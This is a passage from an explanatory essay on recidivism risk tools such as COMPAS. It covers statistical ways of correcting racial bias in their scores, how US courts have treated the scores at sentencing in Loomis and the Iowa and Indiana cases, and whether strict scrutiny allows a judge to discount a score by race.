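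Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention ways to reduce the harm without separate cut points. A court could raise the cut point for everyone, which would lower the number of people wrongly detained in every group. It could also supervise high-risk defendants in the community, so that a mistaken label does them less harm.

### When arrests overstate reoffending

The two-group example has so far assumed that every recorded rearrest was for a real offence that the police would have pursued in either group. Suppose that one in five of the rearrests in group A's lower band happened only because police watch group A more heavily. The band has 250 people and 130 recorded rearrests, a rate of 52%. Subtracting those 26 rearrests leaves 104, so the band's risk on a basis comparable with the other group is about 42%.

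If the court means to label people high risk when their chance of reoffending is at least 50%, removing the label from this band corrects an error. People in group B's lower band keep the label because their risk is higher, at 52%, so the change does not treat equal risks unequally.

The same error may not change every label. If one in five rearrests in group A's upper band also came from heavier policing, excluding them would lower the band's risk from 68% to about 54%, and its 250 people would still be above the court's line. If the court drew the line at 40%, the lower band would stay above it too.

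The error also varies along the scale, from about 14 percentage points in the upper band to 10 in the lower band and 2 for someone with a recorded risk of 10%. A flat subtraction, such as Meyn's, would match these errors only by chance. The one-in-five figure is invented, and the real share depends on the offence.

### Separate tracks

A developer can correct a particular input instead of the final score. A tool with separate tracks uses different predictors or weights for each group. *Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* gives the example of two men awaiting sentence for burglary, one Black and one white, who each have two earlier convictions for drug possession. Everything else in their files is the same and gives each man six points. The white track adds two points for each drug conviction, while the Black track adds one because police target Black people more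 often for drug arrests. The high-risk label starts at ten points, so the white man receives it with ten and the Black man, with eight, does not.

White defendant: 6 + (2 × 2) = 10, high risk

Black defendant: 6 + (2 × 1) = 8, not high risk

This adjustment targets label bias more precisely than a subtraction does, since a Black defendant with no drug convictions gets no reduction. It still gives different labels to two men with the same file, and scholars disagree about whether that is easier to defend than using separate cut points.

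A developer would usually estimate the weights by fitting the formula to each group's records separately. This is statistically sound because a fact such as stable housing may help predict rearrest much more in one group than in another, in which case a shared weight will be wrong for both. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend separate models for this problem, provided the outcome is accurately recorded.

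A Black track fitted to arrest records will predict the arrests of Black people under current policing. It may give an old drug conviction less weight if such a conviction is a weak sign of future arrest. But if police keep arresting Black people more readily, the track will predict those extra arrests too. To remove their effect from the score, the developer would have to set some weights using evidence from outside the arrest records, as is implicit in the burglary example.

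Separate tracks also don't always favour the group that people are worried about. Black defendants with low COMPAS scores in Broward County were rearrested somewhat more often than white defendants with the same scores, so a track fitted to those records would tend to raise those Black defendants' scores. The gain in accuracy may also be small. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues added race to their Broward model, it ranked defendants no better, although adding one input is a smaller change than estimating every weight separately for each group.

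*Using algorithms to address trade‐offs inherent in predicting recidivism* (Skeem and Lowenkamp, 2020) reports a larger test, using a matched sample of 67,784 Black and white people under federal supervision. Officers had assessed all of them with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, and the outcome was arrest for a violent crime. The study compared three ways of handling race: leaving it out of the algorithm, "blinding" the algorithm to race's effects, and giving the algorithm access to it. The usual way to blind an algorithm is to include race while estimating the weights, so that other inputs do not stand in for it, and then to score everyone as if they were the same race.

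All the versions ranked people about equally well, with areas under the curve of 0.71 to 0.72. But the correlation between score and race ranged from zero to 0.21, where 1 would mean that race fully determined the score. A correlation of zero means that Black and white people have the same average score, which is the goal of Meyn's cap. It seems that a developer can equalize the averages with almost no loss in overall ranking accuracy.

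If two groups have different rearrest rates but the same average score, a given score cannot correspond to the same likelihood of rearrest in both. Skeem and Lowenkamp found that giving the algorithm access to race could produce the best calibration and the smallest imbalance in error rates, which calls into question the common practice of leaving race out. Their data suit the sentencing question better than most because the people in them had already been convicted. But the matching may have made the two groups more alike than they would be in an ordinary court, where the trade-offs could be larger.

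### Giving the score less weight

A judge cannot change the weights inside COMPAS, but can decide how much the result should count. Suppose a judge combines the tool's estimate with an estimate of his own:

final estimate = w × (risk implied by the score) + (1 − w) × (judge's own estimate)

The weight w runs from 0, where the judge ignores the score, to 1, where he relies on it completely. If the judge's own estimate is the group's average, a lower w moves every score towards that average, which is the right correction for a score that predicts weakly. With an average of 50% and w at one half, a 70% risk becomes 60% and a 30% risk becomes 40%. A judge who reduces the weight only when the score is high is showing leniency rather than distrust of the tool.

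Discarding all individual information about a group's members can decide the outcome for the whole group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a court that detains people above a 30% risk, and two groups in which 20% of people reoffend. For one group, the tool separates people whose risk is 10%, 20% and 40%, and the court detains those at 40%. For the other, an official discards the individual information and rates everyone at the average of 20%, so the court detains nobody. The ratings are calibrated and the threshold is the same for both groups, but the official has caused the court to release the riskiest members of the favoured group. A judge who disregards the score for one race and relies on the group's average would have the same effect without intending to. If that average were above 30%, the judge would detain everyone in the group.

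The result then depends on what the judge uses instead of the score. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated a well-known experiment in which ordinary people had predicted reoffending about as accurately as an algorithm. They got nearly the same result under the original conditions, but algorithms did better than people in three other datasets. The algorithms' lead was especially large when participants got no immediate feedback on their predictions. Algorithms also did better when both they and the participants had more information about the defendant.

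Sentencing looks more like these harder conditions, because a judge has a thick file and may not learn for years, if ever, whether a defendant reoffended. But the experiment concerns predictions made from a list of facts, and judges sometimes know something about a defendant that the tool does not.

### A correction that leaves race out

Engel and colleagues replaced COMPAS's prediction with a statistical one instead of a judge's. They were concerned with a different bias, against defendants in general. They set aside 1,440 of 5,759 defendants from Broward County for testing and asked what would happen if a judge jailed everyone at or above a given score. With a cutoff of four, the judge would wrongly jail 577 defendants in the test group and wrongly release 73. With a cutoff of seven, the judge would wrongly jail 239 and wrongly release 275.

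They then trained a neural network, a flexible kind of statistical model, for each possible line. Each network used defendants' records, excluding race, to predict when a decision based on the COMPAS score would be wrong, and reversed the decisions it predicted were wrong. After this correction, the judge would release 82% of the people who did not reoffend but jail only 39% of those who did.

The improvement is smaller than it first appears. With the line at seven and no correction, the judge would have released 74% of the people who did not reoffend and jailed 46% of those who did. The share of correct decisions rose from about 64% to 67%. Most of the benefit to people who did not reoffend came from treating everyone more leniently, which a judge could also do by raising the line to eight or nine.

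The correction reduced the racial difference in errors, but Black defendants who did not reoffend were still more likely to be jailed than white defendants who did not. Engel and colleagues explain that they aimed their method at accuracy, not race. One would expect the remaining difference from Chouldechova's identity. A court that wants to equalize these error rates will have to use race, directly or indirectly.

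### Over-correction and correcting twice

A discount overcorrects when it is larger than the error. In the policing example, group A's lower band had a recorded risk of 52% and a comparable risk of 42%, so the recorded figure was ten points too high. A judge who treated these people as if their risk were 30% would underestimate it by twelve points.

The law professor Aziz Huq, whose work Meyn discusses, worries that this could release dangerous people into the communities that the adjustment is supposed to help. Huq would set each group's cut point where the harm that detention does to that group equals the safety it brings. Among low-risk people, he expects this to make the cut point clearly more lenient for Black defendants, whose families and neighbourhoods suffer more from each additional detention, but he expects little difference among high-risk people. Meyn replies that nobody has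 established that the extra policing and detention make these communities safer. Both positions depend on the effects of imprisonment, which a risk score does not measure.

Lowering a person's score can also hurt them if a higher score would have brought help. Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, built a model for the Los Angeles City Attorney to pick out 150 people likely to return to the justice system within six months, so that staff could prepare plans for treatment and other social services. Discounting Black people's scores in that programme would move them down the list and give the help to someone else. Sentencing courts use scores both to decide on prison and to assign treatment, so the same discount could keep a defendant out of prison but also out of a drug programme.

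Two people can over-correct a score if each adjusts it for the same problem without knowing about the other. The separate track had already reduced the score of the Black defendant with two drug convictions from ten to eight. If the judge has read about drug policing and takes off two more points, the defendant's score falls to six, and his drug convictions no longer add anything to it.

COMPAS scores may already be adjusted by group, which can be hard to notice. COMPAS ranks each defendant within a "norm group", which may depend on sex, as in Michigan, and on whether its members were in prison, in jail or on probation. If a county ranked defendants only against others of the same race, the riskiest tenth of each race would get a ten and average scores would already be equal, so subtracting points from Black defendants' scores would correct for race a second time.

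In one description of their data, Engel and colleagues list race among the norm groups, the groups within which COMPAS ranks defendants. That is hard to reconcile with ProPublica's figures for the same county, which imply that COMPAS rated about 59% of Black defendants medium or high risk, compared with 35% of white defendants. If a group's raw scores are low, ranking within the group raises its members' scores, so a discount would undo that adjustment instead of repeating it. A judge therefore needs to know whether the tool has already raised or lowered the score.

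Judges may also resist the adjustment. The researchers Bo Cowgill and Megan Stevenson warn that judges will rely less on a tool if they learn that its developer built social preferences into it, and that a judge who dislikes the adjustment may compensate so strongly that racial disparities grow. Meyn answers that a county would publish the size of the subtraction, so judges would have no reason to imagine it was larger than it is. The county could also track judges' decisions and speak to those who depart unusually far from the scores.

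Meyn adds that periodically recalculating the group averages would reveal any resistance from judges, but this seems too hopeful. The averages come from scores, not sentences, so a judge who offset every subtraction with a harsher sentence would not change them at first. The effect would appear only later, when defendants returned to court with those harsher sentences on their records.

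## How American courts have treated risk scores at sentencing

A judge needs legal authority to lower a score by any of these methods. American appeal courts have mostly dealt with whether a judge may look at a score at all, how much of the assessment the defence may see, and who has to show that a tool is unsound. They largely let trial judges decide how much weight to give a score, but have said little about whether judges may weigh scores differently for one racial group.

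The leading decision is *Loomis*, from which Wisconsin's caution about minority offenders comes.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected to a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. Prosecutors said he had driven the car during the shooting, and Loomis said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three, but under the plea agreement the judge could still take them into account.

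Loomis scored high on all three COMPAS scales in his pre-sentence report. In the same report, the corrections department warned that scores are not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still told the judge that the high scores were factors in choosing the sentence. Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the results of the risk tools. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision after release, out of a possible seventeen and a half years.

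Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment, and that the court did not know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Judge Horne refused, explaining that he had used the scores only to corroborate his other findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them.

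### Secrecy and the individual sentence

On appeal, Loomis relied on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He did not invoke equal protection, the guarantee against unjustified discrimination, or make any claim about race.

Loomis argued first that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check his scores, because Northpointe kept the weights secret. He compared his case to *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence partly on the basis of information that the defence never saw. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found the comparison imperfect because Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the COMPAS report, which listed 21 questions and answers about his history, including twelve earlier arrests. He could have corrected any wrong answer, or argued that other facts made the scores misleading.

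This kind of access helps a defendant correct the information used in the score, but not the weight the formula gives it. If the report lists twelve arrests and there were really nine, the defendant can prove the error. If twelve is right but the formula gives arrests too much weight, checking the answers will not reveal the problem. The access that satisfied the court therefore does little to help anyone prove label bias.

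Loomis's second argument was that COMPAS describes groups, so a judge who uses it is not sentencing the individual. Thompson had compared its scoring to the way insurers rate groups of drivers. The court accepted that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders rather than particular high-risk individuals, and that a sentence based on a score alone would raise a due process problem. But it thought a score considered with other evidence gives the judge fuller information about the defendant, and it expected judges to depart from scores that did not fit. The court also rejected an argument about the tool's use of sex (see the section on sex).

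The research on COMPAS's accuracy was mixed. A New York study had found the general recidivism scale satisfactory. A 2007 report for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners. A 2010 study for the same system found that the general scale met the conventional standard, an area under the curve of 0.70, but the violence scale did not. Nobody had completed a validation study on a Wisconsin population. The justices wrote that they were "not in a position to evaluate" the reliability of this research.

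### Permitted and forbidden uses

The court upheld the sentence and set rules for later cases. A Wisconsin judge may consider a COMPAS score as one factor in diverting a low-risk offender from prison, in assessing whether an offender can be supervised safely and effectively in the community, and in setting the terms of probation or supervision and the response to violations. The judge may not use the score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The score also may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether community supervision would work. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

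These rules are hard to reconcile, because diverting a low-risk offender from prison and concluding that supervision would be unsafe are both decisions about whether someone goes to prison. The rules are consistent only if a score can contribute to such a decision without settling it. Chief Justice Roggensack drew this distinction in a concurring opinion, saying that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

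That distinction is hard to apply to Loomis himself. Horne had named the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court nonetheless concluded that he had given them "little or no weight", largely because he later said the sentence would have been the same without them. A defendant whose score was too high therefore faces a second obstacle, because an appeal court can uphold the sentence on the judge's other reasons without deciding whether the score was right.

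The court required every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS assessment to state the limits on its use. It also required five cautions:

- Northpointe treats the tool as proprietary, so nobody outside the company can see how it weighs the factors or determines the scores.
- The scores come from group data and identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
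- The tool compares defendants to a national sample, with no completed validation study for Wisconsin, and it needs constant monitoring and updating as populations change.
- The developer intended COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The justices expected officials to revise this list of cautions as new research appeared. Horne had not seen them when he sentenced Loomis. The court did not think that mattered, because one purpose of the cautions was to stop judges from giving scores too much weight, and in its view Horne had not done that.

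Justice Abrahamson joined the decision but would have required trial judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths and weaknesses and its relevance to the particular sentence. She also described how little her colleagues had understood about COMPAS. At the hearing, the justices repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet the majority refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, which had offered to explain.

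### What the caution about minority offenders leaves out

The third caution gives no figure for the error and cites no study. It also doesn't specify whether a judge should adjust upward or downward, which is easy to miss because readers naturally assume downward.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court gave three reasons for this caution. The first was a concern that risk tools place minority offenders in higher categories because of factors they may not control, such as family background and education. The second was that some studies had found COMPAS more predictive for white offenders than for Black offenders. The third was ProPublica's result on false positives. Only the second reason implies that any scores are wrong, and correcting for the weaker prediction would raise Black defendants' low scores as well as lower their high ones.

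The timing may partly explain this. ProPublica published its study on 23 May 2016, about seven weeks after the oral argument and seven weeks before the ruling. The justices knew that Northpointe disputed the analysis, but the lawyers had no chance to argue about it at the hearing, and research reconciling the two positions was only beginning to appear.

A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, also titled *State v. Loomis*, first criticised the decision for encouraging judges to be sceptical of risk scores while doing little to tell them how much to discount a score. A judge who doesn't know how strong the criticisms are might discount too little or too much. The comment also doubted that a written warning could overcome the influence of a score, because people tend to stay close to a figure they have already seen, even a poor one (an effect called anchoring), and seldom go against an algorithm's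 recommendation. It preferred stricter measures, such as excluding tools whose methods are secret or restricting them until more studies exist.

The best reply is that appeal courts do not generally fix the weight of a single fact at sentencing. No rule sets how many months remorse is worth, for example. The Wisconsin justices expected trial judges to use their discretion on each defendant's score, and they repeated the earlier holding of *State v. Samsa* that a court may rely on some parts of a COMPAS assessment and reject others. A fixed discount would also have been a mistake, because the evidence in 2016 did not support one and the right correction varies with the type of offence and with local policing.

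This answers the complaint that the court should have set a number, but it does not really answer the one about information, because a judge with full discretion still needs a reason to choose one weight over another.

A Wisconsin judge who relies on an improper factor misuses sentencing discretion, and Roggensack's opinion gives race as an example of an improper factor. A judge who reads the third caution and then lowers only minority defendants' scores may be breaking that rule. Giving every defendant's COMPAS score less weight would avoid the problem, but a caution about minority offenders is a weak reason to doubt a white defendant's score. The court put the caution before every sentencing judge without explaining which of these responses it would accept.

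### Access to the assessment

Courts have been most willing to help defendants who could not see their own assessments. In *State v Walls* (2017), a Kansas Court of Appeals case, the defendant had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and state guidelines called for probation. He scored as high risk on an LSI-R assessment, which under Kansas law allowed the judge to place him under community corrections instead of ordinary court supervision. Walls thought the rating was wrong because he had no drug or alcohol problem and his earlier offences were all nonviolent misdemeanours.

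The defendant's lawyer asked for the completed assessment but received only the cover page, which gave totals under general headings. The trial judge refused to order the release of the rest. A statute gave the defence access to "diagnostic reports", but the judge reasoned that the assessment didn't qualify because only a medical provider can diagnose.

The Kansas Court of Appeals disagreed. It held that the assessment was part of the pre-sentence report, which the statute also covered. It also held that withholding the assessment had violated due process, because Walls could not challenge information that the judge had to rely on. The court cancelled the sentence and ordered a new hearing at which Walls could see the questions, the answers and the points for each. The opinion is unpublished, which limits its value as a precedent.

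*Walls* goes a little further than *Loomis*, because the points for each question show a defendant what raised the total. But Walls had not asked for proprietary material, and the court's order expressly excluded it. Neither decision gives a defendant the right to see how a developer chose the weights.

Seven years earlier, the Indiana Supreme Court had been less generous to a defendant assessed with the same instrument. Malenchik, the 20-year-old with an LSI-R score of 41, complained that the defence did not get the scoring sheets before the hearing. Dickson, writing for a unanimous court, answered that defendants receive the pre-sentence report with the results, and can then present contrary evidence or challenge the assessment's usefulness in their own case. Both are harder to do without the scoring sheets.

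This kind of access mainly helps with errors in one person's score. A defendant of any race who finds that a few old drug arrests account for several points can ask the judge to discount them. But a lawyer needs data on thousands of other people to show that the tool overstates risk for Black defendants generally.

### Proving that a tool is unsound

No court in these cases held a risk tool invalid. The justices in *Malenchik* were the most supportive, finding the LSI-R reliable enough for judges to consider. They encouraged judges to use scoring models and disapproved of a lower court's view that such models undercut individual sentencing. The ordinary rules on scientific evidence did not help Malenchik because Indiana, like Wisconsin, does not apply them at sentencing.

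Malenchik also argued that the LSI-R was discriminatory because it considered family trouble, economic status and social circumstances; he did not base the argument on race. Dickson replied that Indiana law already requires pre-sentence reports to cover such matters, and that research shows instruments built on them can predict reoffending. This fairly answers the claim that judges should never hear about a defendant's finances, but it does not address whether the instrument predicts equally well for different groups, which nobody had asked the court to decide.

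Iowa's judges have had several chances to rule on whether a risk tool is valid, but have mostly decided the cases on procedure. On 14 December 2018, the Iowa Supreme Court decided three appeals involving the state's instrument, the Iowa Risk Revised. In the first, the court of appeals had ruled that a judge abused his or her discretion by considering such tools because no statute or administrative rule specifically authorised them, according to the Iowa Judicial Branch's *State of Iowa v. Sean David Gordon* (2018). The supreme court held that Gordon could not raise his due process argument for the first time on appeal. It decided the other two the same way, in *State v. Buesing* (2018), a theft case, and *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (2018). The law professor Douglas Berman, quoted in *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn't) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (American Judges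 Association, 2018), described the court as dodging the question.

The score seems to have weighed heavily in Guise's sentence. He had pleaded guilty to burglary in exchange for the prosecution recommending a suspended sentence. The pre-sentence report's only sentence on the tool said that he should be supervised at an intensive level. The trial judge cited that risk level as the reason for rejecting the agreement, according to the court of appeals' opinion at the Caselaw Access Project, and sentenced him to up to ten years in prison. Guise later argued that someone should have told the judge about the tool's limits, including the studies on minority offenders, which in effect was a request for Wisconsin's cautions. The Iowa Supreme Court did not decide whether he was entitled to them.

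Justice Appel agreed with the outcome in Guise's case but described at length what a serious challenge to a risk tool would require. Defendants in Iowa usually get the pre-sentence report only a few days before the hearing. A lawyer who wants to show that a tool is unreliable, or that its use of housing, employment and education weighs more heavily on people of colour, will probably need an expert. A poor defendant needs the court's approval to hire one, and the state will want its own. All this could take weeks, and a defendant who would otherwise be released on probation might spend that time in jail.

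Appel also asked whether the Iowa tool counted arrests that had not led to convictions. Iowa judges cannot consider such arrests directly, and he saw no reason to allow them in through a score. This argument may be more promising than one about race. If a court accepted it, the tool would have to drop those arrests for everyone, which would most help the defendants whom police most readily arrest on weak grounds.

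The court then put the burden of proof on defendants. In *State v. Headley* (2019), it found that the sentencing court did not abuse its discretion by considering the tools on their face, as they appeared in the pre-sentence report. In *State of Iowa vs. Demetrias Martin* (2024), Martin's lawyer objected at sentencing that the report gave only a conclusion, high risk, with no questions, answers or criteria that he could test. The trial judge partly agreed and gave the score minimal weight because she did not know what had gone into it. The supreme court upheld the sentence. The objection was not enough because Martin had produced no evidence of "some actual unsoundness" in the assessment, though he had had the report for two months and could have called its author as a witness.

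The rule makes a tool harder to challenge when the report explains less about it, and Martin's complaint was that he had been given nothing to examine. Still, a court would understandably want evidence before it rejects a tool. The court did not decide what the state must show to prove that a tool is validated.

When Ryan Matthew Allen was resentenced for robbery, his risk assessment listed his employment as unsatisfactory, although he was working as a barber in prison. In *State of Iowa v. Ryan Matthew Allen* (2025), the Iowa Court of Appeals held that he had not shown the entry to be wrong, since the tool might count only work in the community. It also found that the trial judge had known about the prison job and taken it into account. The month before, the same court had rejected another challenge to a risk assessment because the defendant had not preserved it for appeal, according to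 a summary by the Iowa Judicial Branch (2025).

A Wisconsin judge reads the cautions about a tool whether or not the defence raises them, but in Iowa the defendant has to prove that something is wrong with the tool.

### The weight a judge may give a score

The clearest statement on how much weight a judge must give a risk score comes from *J.S. v. State* (2010), which the Indiana Supreme Court decided on the same day as *Malenchik*. The defendant, convicted of child molesting, had a fairly low LSI-R score and argued that the trial judge should have treated it as a reason for leniency. The supreme court refused to review the judge's decision to give the score no mitigating weight, and added that the judge would have been entitled to ignore it altogether.

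Under both decisions, Indiana courts cannot treat an LSI-R score as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance or use it to determine the length of a sentence. A judge may use the score to help decide whether to suspend the sentence, how to design probation and whether to order treatment. As an exception, a jury can count a low score in the defendant's favour when the sentence may be death or life without parole.

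Iowa law gives risk scores a larger role in robbery cases. Judges must consider a validated risk assessment when they decide how much of the sentence a robber has to serve before becoming eligible for parole. Martin had a 25-year sentence, and his minimum could be set between 50% and 70% of it, or 12.5 to 17.5 years. The judge chose 70%, mainly because of the harm to the victim and the community. A lower score could in principle take years off such a minimum, whereas in Indiana or Wisconsin it should affect only how or where someone serves a sentence, or whether the judge suspends it.

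Under these rulings, a judge has wide discretion to treat a score of eight as weak evidence. The judge in Martin's case did so because she could not see how the tool worked, and no higher court objected. But her reason was unrelated to Martin's race and would have applied to anyone with the same report. None of these decisions ordered, approved or reversed a discount based on race. Judges' general freedom to decide how much weight a score deserves does not establish that they may base that decision on race.

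### Why racial disparity alone rarely wins

Loomis, Malenchik and the Iowa defendants relied mainly on rules about fair and accurate sentencing. A defendant could instead argue that a tool denies Black people equal protection because it wrongly labels them high risk more often. Two US Supreme Court decisions make that argument very difficult.

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court considered a written test for police recruits in Washington, DC, which Black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants. It held that an unequal effect does not by itself violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. A challenger must also prove a discriminatory purpose. An unequal effect can be evidence of that purpose, but it is seldom enough to prove it.

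The Court applied the rule to sentencing in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After accounting for many other factors, the study found that defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as those charged with killing Black people. The Court assumed the study was sound but ruled against him 5–4, holding that he had to show that the people who decided his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose, or that Georgia had kept the death penalty because of its racial effect.

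A defendant with a COMPAS score would struggle to show either. Race is not an input, and the developer can explain that it chose criminal history and similar facts because they predict rearrest. State officials can say they wanted to reduce reoffending. Proof that they knew about ProPublica's figures and kept using the tool would not show that they used it to burden Black defendants.

Statistics about a risk tool are better evidence than McCleskey's in one respect. His study combined the decisions of many different juries, and the Court doubted that it showed anything about his own. COMPAS applies one formula to everyone it assesses with the same scale, so a systematic error found in other people's scores probably affects a new defendant's score too. A defendant can therefore argue more easily that a particular score is inaccurate, but the statistics still don't prove a discriminatory purpose.

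Under the purpose requirement, a tool does not violate equal protection merely because it unintentionally burdens Black defendants. A judge who tries to correct that disparity by lowering a defendant's score because the defendant is Black, however, is using race intentionally and must satisfy strict scrutiny.

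## Whether the US Constitution lets a judge lower a score because of race

Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that its use of race serves a compelling interest, meaning one important enough to justify treating people differently by race. It must also show that it uses race no more than that interest requires, which is called narrow tailoring. The Supreme Court has never applied this test to a discounted risk score, but under its recent decisions a discount for Black defendants would very probably fail both parts.

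The challenge would most likely come from a white defendant who wants the same reduction. Meyn compares him to Allan Bakke, a white applicant to a California medical school that reserved 16 of its 100 places for minority applicants. In 1978 the Court let Bakke sue without proving that he would otherwise have been admitted, because he had lost the chance to compete for every place. The comparison is imperfect because abolishing the reserved places improved Bakke's chances, while abolishing the reduction would not change the white defendant's score. But the white defendant may be able to show exactly how the same reduction would have changed his result, which Bakke could not do.

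### A discount as a racial classification

A racial classification sorts individuals by race to decide how to treat them. A judge makes one by treating a Black man's risk score of eight as a six while leaving a white man's eight unchanged when their files are the same.

Even a slight adjustment for race needs the full justification that strict scrutiny requires, whether or not the judge also considered other factors. In redistricting cases, strict scrutiny applies only if race was the predominant reason for a boundary, but in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) the Supreme Court treated this rule as specific to redistricting. In almost every other context, the constitutional rule is that race should play no part in a government decision.

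Meyn mentions another way around strict scrutiny. A police department that has been stopping drivers because of their race does not have to satisfy that test before it ends the practice, and a county could argue that a discount likewise just ends discrimination. The analogy works for a county that removes a biased input from its tool, but less well for a discount, which adds a racial distinction to a formula that had none.

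### Why a benign purpose does not avoid the test

In *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995), a white-owned company lost a guardrail contract under a federal programme that rewarded contractors for hiring disadvantaged firms and presumed that minority-owned firms were disadvantaged. The Supreme Court held that strict scrutiny applies to every racial classification by any level of government, including one meant to help a minority. The Court reasoned that judges cannot tell from a stated good intention whether a classification repairs an injustice or rests on a stereotype or favouritism, and that strict scrutiny is supposed to be how they find out.

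Some scholars and dissenting justices have argued instead that the Equal Protection Clause exists to undo racial subordination. Courts would then apply a milder test to measures that repair racial harm than to measures that inflict it. Meyn is sympathetic to this view but concedes that it "finds no traction in the doctrine".

Strict scrutiny also applies in criminal justice. California's prisons used to house new arrivals temporarily with cellmates of their own race to prevent gang violence. In *Johnson v. California* (2005), the state asked the Court to review this practice under the lenient standard it uses for other prison rules. The Court refused, saying that an exemption for prisons would undermine its efforts to rid criminal justice of racial prejudice. It sent the case back for a lower court to apply strict scrutiny, but said the special dangers of prisons might justify racial classifications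 in some contexts. A sentencing judge who uses race therefore faces strict scrutiny too.

### The interests the Supreme Court accepts

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023), a race-conscious admissions programme had to satisfy strict scrutiny, avoid using race as a stereotype or a negative, and eventually end. The universities' programmes failed all three requirements. The universities had justified them by interests such as training future leaders, which the Court found too vague for judges to measure.

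In its 2023 decision, the Court also said that it had accepted only two interests as compelling outside higher education. These are avoiding imminent and serious danger in prisons, such as a race riot, and remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law.

*Callais* applied that list to a remedial measure. After the 2020 census, Louisiana adopted a map of six congressional districts, one with a Black majority. A federal judge held that the map probably violated the Voting Rights Act because it lacked a second such district. Louisiana drew one, and other voters challenged the new map as racial discrimination. The Court ruled for them, 6–3. It held that complying with the Voting Rights Act can be a compelling interest, but that the Act, correctly read, had not required the second district. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) describes the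 ruling as significantly narrowing claims that a map dilutes minority votes.

The most important part of *Callais* for sentencing is its account of when past discrimination justifies using race. The government must identify the specific discrimination and determine "the precise scope of the injury" it wants to remedy. It has no compelling interest in remedying past discrimination across an industry or region, or the effects of discrimination by society at large. The institution using race must itself have a "strong basis in evidence" for concluding that its remedy is necessary.

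### Applying these rules to a discount

A Wisconsin judge who lowers a score because of the caution in the pre-sentence report could not meet these conditions. The caution does not specify a police force, period or unlawful act, and it does not estimate the error. Even the better research, such as the Harris County study, does not estimate the error for an individual courtroom.

The judge also could not rely on the fact that the Wisconsin Supreme Court required the caution. Louisiana drew its second district because a federal judge had said the law probably required one. The US Supreme Court called this "understandable" but still held the map unconstitutional.

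A county could make a stronger case with evidence of identified discrimination and its measured effect on scores. Suppose a court has found that one police department unlawfully targeted Black drivers for drug searches from 2015 to 2019, and researchers have shown that the resulting arrests add a point, on average, to the scores of the people arrested. Subtracting a point from every Black defendant's score would still be too broad a remedy, because it would help people whom that department never stopped.

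The county could limit the discount to Black defendants with a drug arrest by that department in those years. But the arrest would then identify most of the people who need a correction, and the county could leave such arrests out of everyone's score instead. Narrow tailoring requires the government to show that workable race-neutral alternatives would not suffice. The county might reply that the police stopped the white drivers lawfully, so ignoring their arrests would discard sound information. The scores would lose some accuracy, but probably not much, and a court would be unlikely to accept a racial classification to avoid that loss.

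The other requirements from the Harvard case are also hard to meet. A discount for every Black defendant assumes that biased policing has inflated each one's record. The Court has objected when states drew districts on the similar assumption that voters of one race think alike. An informal discount also has no end point, because the judge applying it cannot know when arrests have stopped overstating offending.

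The Harvard decision still allowed universities to consider an applicant's own account of how race had affected their life. Similarly, a defendant at sentencing might show that particular arrests came from discriminatory stops. A judge who then gives those arrests less weight is responding to evidence about them, and could do the same for a defendant of any race who proved a similar wrong.

Well before these decisions, several scholars doubted that race-based adjustments would survive in court. In Meyn's summary, Aziz Huq expected them to meet significant constitutional resistance, and Sandra Mayson thought strict scrutiny might rule them out. Deborah Hellman went furthest, calling different thresholds for each racial group "legally prohibited", though she thought separate tracks might be defensible. The later cases considerably strengthen these doubts. In 2021 a county could still cite the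 Court's approval of race-conscious university admissions to show that it would accept a purpose other than repairing specific unlawful acts.

### Race as evidence of dangerousness

A judge might also justify a discount on grounds of accuracy instead of remedy, by claiming that a score of eight means a lower risk for a Black man than for a white man. The law professor Melissa Hamilton, whom Meyn cites, suggested that adding race to a risk tool could be narrowly tailored if it significantly improved prediction. The main obstacle to this argument is *Buck v. Davis* (2017).

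Duane Buck was on death row in Texas, where jurors in capital cases must consider whether the defendant will be dangerous in future. His own lawyers had called a psychologist whose report listed his race, "Black", as increasing the probability that he would be. The Supreme Court held that his lawyers had represented him so badly that they violated his right to counsel. According to a summary by the UNC School of Government (2017), the Court also called it "patently unconstitutional" for a state to present a defendant's race as a sign of future danger.

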